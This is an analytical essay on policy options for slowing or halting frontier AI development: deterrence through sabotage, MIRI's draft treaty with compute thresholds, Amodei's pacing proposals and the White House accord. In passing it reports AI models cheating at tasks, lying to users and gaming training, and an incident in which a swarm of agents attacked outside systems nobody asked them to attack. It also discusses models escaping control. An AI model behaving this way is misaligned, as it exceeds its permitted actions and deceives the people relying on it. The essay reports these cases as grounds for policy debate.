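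Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't help. At half speed the lead lasts a year, but in that year the developers also move six months closer to the dangerous models, so they still reach them only six months later than they would have at full speed. Two other changes do help. Export controls might slow the rival, and AI systems might speed up the safety research. This table gives the months of safety work that the leader would finish before the rival caught up, out of the 24 it needs:

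| | Safety research at its usual pace | AI triples the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Rival at full speed | 6 | 18 |
| Rival at half speed | 12 | 36 |
| Rival steals the leader's models at the start | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the six cases is enough, and it requires both changes. The argument for relying on a lead is therefore much stronger for someone who expects AI to do a large share of alignment research, as OpenAI and Anthropic hope. Even allowing for that help, Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long" (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

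Theft could eliminate the lead. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano said that if a developer built very powerful AI and then delayed using it for safety reasons, the system or its underlying methods might well leak. Patel (2026) writes in *Paul Christiano* that China could therefore steal a superintelligence partway through its development, and American laboratories could then no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

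The six-month lead also belongs to the country, not to any one company. An American company's closest competitor is usually another American company, which may be only weeks behind. To use the national lead, American companies would have to stop together, so even this strategy needs a domestic agreement or law.

One company could still pause first. Irving (2026) suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a leading laboratory announce a pause in its capability research and move the staff to alignment and products. If its rivals didn't follow, it would resume the research. The company would risk only part of its lead, and it could define the pause to suit its own teams instead of negotiating a definition with everyone else.

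### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), starts from the premise that a country may try to stop a rival from turning a lead into dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They reject a moratorium because states would not trust one another to keep it. They also reject a US project to build superintelligence first and monopolise it, because China or Russia would see this as a threat to its own survival and try to wreck the project.

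Instead, Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn that danger into a system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Suppose a US laboratory sets thousands of AI systems to work on AI research with no human involvement. Chinese spies find out, and China warns the United States to stop. If the work continues, China secretly corrupts the training runs. Next it might openly hack the data centres, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. The United States can back down at each step. Because the United States expects this escalation, it doesn't start the project, and the same threat restrains China.

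Neither side has to believe the other's promises. Each relies on its own spies and weapons, and on the fact that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to hide. To keep the system stable, states would explain in advance what they would attack and why, and avoid shielding their projects so heavily that a rival panics. They could later add inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would accept verification more readily under this pressure than under a voluntary halt, and they hope deterrence will hold for some years until a more stable arrangement replaces it.

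Critics mostly accept that states may threaten each other in this way, but doubt that the threats will keep the peace. AI improves by small steps, which are harder to recognize than a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China would act if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is one clear line, and that vague lines can deter too. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has taken the grid down.

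A state also has to detect when a rival has crossed the line. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that this is harder than the scheme's designers admit. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the reasoning is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win a state the right to inspect its rival, but the state can't tell when to carry out the threat without those inspections.

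Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises described by MIRI, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. A delay may not be enough to deter a government if the prize is world dominance. Rivals would then have to threaten targets outside AI as well, which makes war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a delay is still useful, and that a country forced to protect its data centres has less to spend on research.

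In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect a US superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would delay US development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but they show that deterrence depends on several uncertain steps. A delay of only six months would give no more time than the lead in the example above.

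A country that wants to keep its lead has to stop spies from stealing its models, but deterrence requires it to leave its projects visible and open to attack. Delaney notes that a supporter of deterrence might even oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, since a rival that can't see or hack a project may bomb it. Alignment research is useful under either strategy, because it shortens any pause the world might need.

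Other critics would change what states threaten, or reduce the need for threats. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which are easier to monitor. RAND, an American research institute, has published two proposals. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, warn against an all-out race for a first-mover advantage and would make the AI industry more resilient instead.

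### Who has changed their mind

Christiano's views on the speed of AI development have changed considerably. In a November 2026 interview, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until both security and alignment are ready. He hasn't given up on technical work, though he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to keep superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find a solution. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke in a personal capacity.

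Amodei's position has changed less. He now supports a coordinated slowdown, but in a post on 30 November he again called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and said authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland treats keeping a lead as a fallback, and would first pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. If China seemed determined to race anyway, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

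Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause. Patel hosted a discussion between him and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, and reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that they mainly disagreed about timing. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China now if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty. That is hard to combine with denying China chips to stay ahead.

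## The case for a treaty that halts frontier development

The most detailed attempt to write such a treaty comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles under which the United States, China and any country that joined them would stop all work that advances general AI capabilities. People could keep using existing models. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. MIRI wrote *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as a preliminary answer to members of Congress and others who had asked what legislation would help.

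### Why the authors want nothing less than a halt

Many experts put the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Scher and colleagues point out that governments strictly regulate industries such as nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a good reason for governments to act, but they could license or slow development instead of halting it. Scher and colleagues reject both alternatives because they believe nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. If they are right, a regulator can't tell which projects deserve a licence, and an international laboratory could lose control of its systems just as a private one could.

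Their evidence is that developers haven't solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into producing content that developers try to block, and models sometimes cheat at tasks or lie to their users. These failures show that developers' control is imperfect, but not how long developers would need to learn to control a superintelligence. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research might want a pause of only a few years. The authors reply that AI systems may already be dangerous by the time they are capable enough to solve the problem. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that could last much longer if necessary.

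Proponents of a treaty also oppose waiting for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. Waiting also allows more chips to spread to more places.

The halt would have to cover every country. If the United States stopped alone, it would soon lose its short lead over China. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the authors think another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

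Like MIRI, the Montreal AI researcher David Krueger wants more than a slowdown. Two days after Amodei called for one in September 2026, Krueger said it would not be enough to avoid disaster (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *‘State of emergency’*).

### Who would run the agreement

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and they could admit others later. The Council could act only if all its members agreed. Each member could also veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, a staff of specialists who would track chips, coordinate inspections and update the technical rules. In an emergency the head of that body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

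The authors chose a small council because it can react quickly and because no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers. Other countries could only make recommendations, and the Council could amend the treaty without their consent. They would still have a practical reason to join, since members would generally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

Taiwan's chip factories are a particular difficulty because China claims the island as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing arrangement for nuclear energy. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear sites.

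If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb its data centres, and other members would promise not to retaliate. These threats resemble those in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but the attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. The Council would then review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

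### How the limits fit together

The treaty would limit computation as a substitute for limiting what models can do, which nobody can measure in advance. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report its code, its data and the computation it planned to use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Anyone could keep using an older model, but nobody could give it more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

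A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would finish it in less than a day. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the frontier in 2025, took about four times as much compute.

Because inspectors can't watch every computer, the proposed treaty would let a person or company keep unmonitored chips equivalent to up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If half of an H100's capacity does useful work, each chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 16 of them perform 8 × 10^15. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10^24 in about four years. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily but would need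 years of continuous training to break the ban.

Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. Scher and colleagues use this faster rate, so their own estimates are one week and two years. The table applies the same rate to clusters of other sizes and adds the time by which they expect governments to have registered each cluster.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
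|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never |

Governments would start with the largest clusters, which could be used to break the ban within hours and are the easiest to find. Most AI chips are in these clusters, so inspectors would be watching most of the world's supply within days. The treaty gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the cap, but the authors expect the smallest to take up to two years to track down. Owners could keep their chips in a large data centre if they accepted monitoring there. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely.

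The cap on chips would not be enough without limits on research. Ten hidden clusters of 16 chips each could reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks if they could work together without losing speed. The treaty therefore restricts research into more efficient chips, better ways of making them, and training across scattered chips.

The proposed treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. The authors use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the cap of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same protection. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which the authors consider wrong even if it were possible. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting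 that the computation needed to match existing models might fall 60-fold a year, in which case the cap would have to drop below one chip in the first year.

The weakest part of the design may now be that it lets people keep running existing models. When it was written, those models didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Models have improved a great deal since then, and checking what people use a model for is much harder than checking whether they are training a new one. A halt that began in 2027 would probably also need to limit how people use the best models.

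### From first talks to a full halt

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they describe a series of steps the United States and China might take. The two countries would start by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against essential systems such as power grids and hospitals. Each would also begin tracking its own chips. Next they would set up secure lines between senior officials, report confidentially to each other every year on their most powerful systems, and give notice of large training runs. The full agreement would take effect only after they had negotiated limits and tested ways to verify them. The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 is the kind of step that would come early in this process.

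MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in 2026, adds that policies often lack political support until a crisis, a near miss or a change in public opinion suddenly provides it. But a long delay would weaken the treaty's thresholds, which MIRI chose on the assumption that it would take effect within one or two years. If negotiations took four years and the computation needed to reach a given capability fell to a third each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025. Negotiators would have to lower the threshold a long way or accept much more capable models.

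The authors leave the conditions for ending the halt open to debate. They suggest waiting until alignment researchers have solved related problems for years and agree on which methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single cautious development project under global monitoring.

### What the halt would cost

The authors concede that a halt would deprive people of useful AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets and impose losses on companies and investors, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

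To preserve some of AI's benefits, MIRI's proposed treaty would allow research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or designing materials, and could exempt self-driving cars and medical systems from the training limits. The loss would still be large if more capable general models would have produced better medicines or scientific discoveries. A critic can also point out that developers have already trained models with hundreds of times more than 10^24 FLOP without causing a catastrophe. MIRI replies that nobody knows how much computation is too much, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. This argument is persuasive if dangerous AI may be close, but it doesn't help anyone judge how much benefit to give up if the danger is probably far away.

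Other critics worry that the limit might be too high to help. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds thought someone might be able to build superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in little more than a day. No government could realistically prevent that, so the commenter wanted a plan that didn't depend on preventing it. MIRI accepts that any threshold is a gamble, and the research restrictions are meant to improve the odds.

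Giving up the lead in AI is a greater sacrifice for someone who thinks the United States could use it well. Critics say less careful countries might overtake those that stop, and that this fear could keep countries from joining. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could hold back countries that never joined.

MIRI compares the agreement to wartime alliances to explain why rivals might cooperate. Churchill detested communism but supported the Soviet Union once Germany invaded it, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists joined forces against Japan. MIRI acknowledges that the danger from superintelligence is less obvious than an invading army. Those alliances also broke down once the common enemy was defeated, or sooner, while a halt might have to last for decades without a visible enemy.

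Inspections would put commercial and military secrets at risk. The draft requires inspectors to work under supervision, forbids them to remove data from a training site and allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. The authors admit that other countries might see these exceptions as unfair. The protections mainly guard against leaks to outsiders. The Coalition Technical Body would still have to give the United States and China everything it learned, so an American company's report on a planned training run would go to the Chinese government.

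*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the broader case for a halt. A critique, *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, warns that a campaign to shut down AI development could put developers and governments into a "crisis mode" and speed up the race before any ban took effect. It adds that MIRI's gradual route could increase this danger by giving developers years of notice.

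The same critic argues that a research ban would hinder safety work, because safety research is hard to separate from capability research. The draft would let officials exempt safety evaluations and permit some sensitive research under supervision. But they would have to decide which alignment methods also make models too capable, and a cautious official might refuse to permit work that the halt was supposed to make time for.

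### The charge of authoritarian control

*Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) criticises an earlier MIRI paper on the technical requirements for a halt, which was written by three of the draft treaty's four authors. It calls that paper an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" and objects to surveillance and kill switches built into chips, compulsory chip tracking and centralised data centres. It argues that such powers invite corruption and abuse and could undermine the freedoms they are supposed to protect.

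The draft treaty includes similar powers over hardware and adds powers over people. Each country would need an agency to keep in contact with researchers in fields close to the banned ones and to punish banned work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. The authors also suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

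They admit that governments could misuse these powers, but they think a race is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and keep some research secret. To limit abuse, they suggest international controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

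Their argument is strong against someone who expects the race to end with one company in control, but weaker against someone who thinks several companies will have similar systems or that governments could supervise development without stopping it. The nuclear precedent is also legally unsettled. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the courts have never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979, the government dropped its case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule.

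How intrusive a treaty would be depends partly on how many people the authorities would need to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be essential. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Watching a few thousand specialists would be intrusive, but governments have done something similar with nuclear scientists. If better methods let small groups build dangerous systems on ordinary computers, the same reasoning would justify watching millions. An early halt might therefore need less surveillance than a late one, if the research restrictions worked.

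The draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and offers them asylum abroad. But the Council that oversees the system would initially consist of two governments, one of which already suppresses dissent, and ordinary citizens would have no clear way to challenge the Council's decisions. MIRI said in November 2025 that it planned to write more about the risk of authoritarianism. None of the post titles on its governance blog, where the latest post is from September 2026, mentions the subject.

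### What other binding proposals would permit

Other proposals also forbid superintelligence for now but allow different kinds of AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to stop developers from building systems that combine high intelligence, broad ability and the freedom to act alone. A system could have one or two of these qualities, so a company could build an excellent drug-design program that left decisions to people. He thinks such tools could provide nearly all the benefits people want, and that humanity could build systems with all three qualities later if it found a way to make them safe. Aguirre's cap on training is much higher than MIRI's.

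*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. It proposes banning AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of the environments they run in. Developers would need a licence for large models and would have to show in advance what those models could not do. Companies that met these conditions could keep improving general-purpose models. But if MIRI is right that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, few developers could meet the conditions honestly, and the licensing system would work much like a ban.

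In 2025, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a global "pause button" that would give governments the means to halt frontier development. It combines chips that enforce limits on computation with chip tracking, licences and caps on production. What developers could build would depend on the limits governments set. MIRI objects to plans that leave the decision to stop until later, because governments might not recognise the danger in time. The proposal also relies on the kind of hardware control that worries MIRI's critics.

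In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an international laboratory that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on such development everywhere else. Companies could still build narrow systems, and member states would share the benefits of the laboratory's work.

A joint laboratory would end the race between its members without stopping frontier research. It would also concentrate extraordinary power in one institution, and it could still fail if nobody there knew how to align the systems they were building. MIRI would permit a globally monitored project only after alignment research had a long record of success, so the two plans differ mainly in when the project begins. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address how to win political support for the moratorium.

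Some legislators want to start with national bans. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). On the same day, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning. A permanent ban would go further than MIRI's treaty, which would let development resume once it was safe. But like any national law, it would need an international agreement to apply to developers abroad.

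## The case for slowing frontier development without stopping it

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing frontier development. The signatories weren't asking anyone to slow down yet, but wanted to give governments and companies an option they currently lack.

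The signatories worried most about the automation of AI research. The leading companies believe they could be close to it, and the signatories saw a real risk that capabilities would then improve faster than people could understand or control them. Extra time would let people deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. But no company or country wants to slow down alone, so the tools for slowing development would have to work across the whole frontier.

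Several signatories work on alignment. Jan Leike once co-led OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence and now works at Anthropic. Chris Olah leads Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anca Dragan of Google also signed, as did Summer Yue, who directs alignment and risk at Meta, and Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI. Senior leaders also signed, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta AI and Anthropic.

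About a hundred of them added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that nobody was willing to quit unilaterally. Carroll expected the new models coming out every couple of weeks to make misuse and misalignment significantly more harmful, and worried that safety work would fall behind. Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, wanted the tools built before anyone needed them. Shengjia Zhao of Meta thought the effort could work only internationally and warned that a bad version could make things worse.

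John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create common knowledge, meaning that each company knows its rivals see the problem and knows that they know it sees the problem too. That can matter a lot if AI development is a stag hunt, in which each developer is careful only if it expects the others to be. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

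Asking for tools doesn't commit anyone to using them, so people who want a delay of a few months and people who want a delay of ten years could both sign. The first detailed plan from the head of a frontier company came two months later.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

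Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR. They would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess alignment. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, because training may have rewarded cheating even if the finished model behaves well in tests. Amodei considers this step the key to verifying any promise about pace, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals.

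Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government help. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei doesn't insist on this order, and he expects some steps to be much harder than others.

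The plan spreads the political risk. Embedded evaluators could be useful even if the United States and China never reached an agreement, whereas most of the benefit of MIRI's treaty depends on both countries joining. But embedding evaluators, the one step a company can take alone, only lets outsiders see what the company is doing, and most of the slowing would come from the other two steps.

### Five principles for a law

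On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law, based on five principles, that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It also described what Anthropic was already doing. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) summarised both and noted that Amodei called Anthropic's measures experiments and not permanent commitments. The table lists each principle beside the closest voluntary measure Anthropic has taken.

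| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's closest voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Published risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with government power to block a release, a training run or internal use | Paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
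| Embedded evaluators | Access roughly like an employee's | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help to build its successors | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment of models past set capability levels without matching safety and security | Delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January |

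The rules on risk assessment and testing would apply to models that a company uses only internally. Most existing rules focus on products, but a model can escape control, or a spy can steal it, before its release. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that the tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. Amodei wanted a defined procedure for blocking a model, so that officials couldn't make arbitrary or secret decisions.

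The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei accepts that AI already makes developers more efficient, but he thinks full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, would be dangerous. Under Anthropic's version, staff may use a new model for safety and security work at once but must wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, which gives the safety teams a short head start.

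How much the wait slows a company depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. Suppose researchers need 120 days to build the next model if the newest one helps them throughout, and they work at two-thirds of that speed with its predecessor. During a 14-day wait they do about 9 days' worth of work, so they lose about 5 days. A 90-day wait costs them 30 days. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds more generally:

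| | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model gives two-thirds of the speed | 5 days lost | 20 days lost | 30 days lost |
| Old model gives one-third of the speed | 9 days lost | 40 days lost | 60 days lost |

The rule has the advantage of slowing progress only a little while AI adds little to research, and slowing it more as recursive self-improvement gets stronger. But Anthropic's 14 days would lengthen the cycle in this example by only 4% to 8%. Someone would also have to decide which models are significantly more capable, and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

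For the last principle, Amodei had suggested two methods in September. One would limit the computation that companies use for capabilities research, and the other would block models that reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second, run by a qualified agency, because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh points out that this method and the testing rule together come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even if no disaster seemed imminent.

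A federal law would mainly set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed it could still be sued for harm. Amodei would combine the law with strict export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection against theft. He argues that these measures would let the United States slow its own companies without letting China catch up.

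### What pacing permits and a halt forbids

Under Amodei's plan, companies could keep training larger models and looking for better methods, both of which MIRI's draft treaty would largely forbid. They could also sell the new models and, once the waiting period ended, use them in capabilities research. He wrote that pacing means making sure that companies take enough time over safety and that outsiders confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

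The two plans also differ in the burden of proof. Under a halt, development stays stopped until people show that it is safe to resume, whereas under pacing it continues until an agency finds that a particular model lacks the right safeguards. A regulator that was slow, understaffed or under political pressure would therefore tend to hold back safe projects under a halt and let dangerous ones through under pacing. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

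Amodei objects to a halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and partly because sick people would wait longer for cures. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Supporters of a treaty can answer the first point, because their halt would bind China too. Amodei doubts that such an agreement is feasible, although his own third step also requires an agreement with China. His is easier to reach, since a government gives up less by slowing down than by stopping. The loss of medical benefits is a real drawback of a halt, and MIRI accepts it.

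Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely is harder to defend, since Hubinger says Anthropic so far has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei could reply that a plan may come from studying better models. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares alignment research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says today's models offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

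That argument can also support a halt. If researchers still have so much to learn from today's models, they could study them for years without building stronger ones. Slowing development is better than halting it only if some dangers appear first in more capable models, and if researchers can study those models before the dangers become unmanageable. Amodei believes even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

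### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. No Chinese company signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon.

The text takes up a single page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

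- **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that models don't break into other systems.
- **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company tests whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation makes its own assessment of the controls.
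- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from all of these groups and see that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

A company could meet all four layers and still train its next model as quickly as its chips allowed. The layers are still useful for pacing, because a limit means little unless somebody checks that companies follow it. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the signatories didn't settle how much access an outside auditor should have, and an auditor who visits once a year sees much less than an evaluator who works at the company every day.

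The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks replied that existing security laws would punish negligent companies, and safety advocates answered that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Under the current accord, an auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to the company's directors, who may have good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

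Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort. Sacks said the companies had accepted responsibility for safety, but Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", as Basu reported.

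The signed statement may still have some effect. Before September, a company without an outside auditor could say that nobody expected it to have one. Now its customers, insurers and a court hearing a negligence case can ask why it didn't do what its chief executive agreed to in writing. This enforcement is weak and works best on companies that care about their reputation.

### Public offerings and the pressure to grow

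Frontier companies were asking investors for enormous sums while discussing restraint. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. In its prospectus, which had leaked in September, the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

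A company that has sold shares on the promise of such growth will find it harder to delay a model. Its rivals can win customers during the delay, and its staff, who often own shares, lose money if the price falls. Staying private doesn't remove the pressure. OpenAI postponed its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

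Amodei's answer is what he calls a race to the top. A company that behaves responsibly attracts better staff, and rivals copy it to compete for them. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

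Nobody outside the companies can easily check how strong this effect is. It is also likely to spread easy practices more than demanding ones. A competitor can publish a risk report with little effort, but copying a six-week delay would set it back six weeks.

Anthropic did make some sacrifices after its shares were on the market. It delayed its next model by six weeks, which is meaningful when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. By the end of November, the company had also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following.

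Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day he announced these measures. A single morning is poor evidence, since AI shares were moving sharply that autumn for many reasons, and investors may have expected the delay to be short or regulation to protect the leading companies. The test will be whether Anthropic keeps to a delay after a rival releases a clearly better model.

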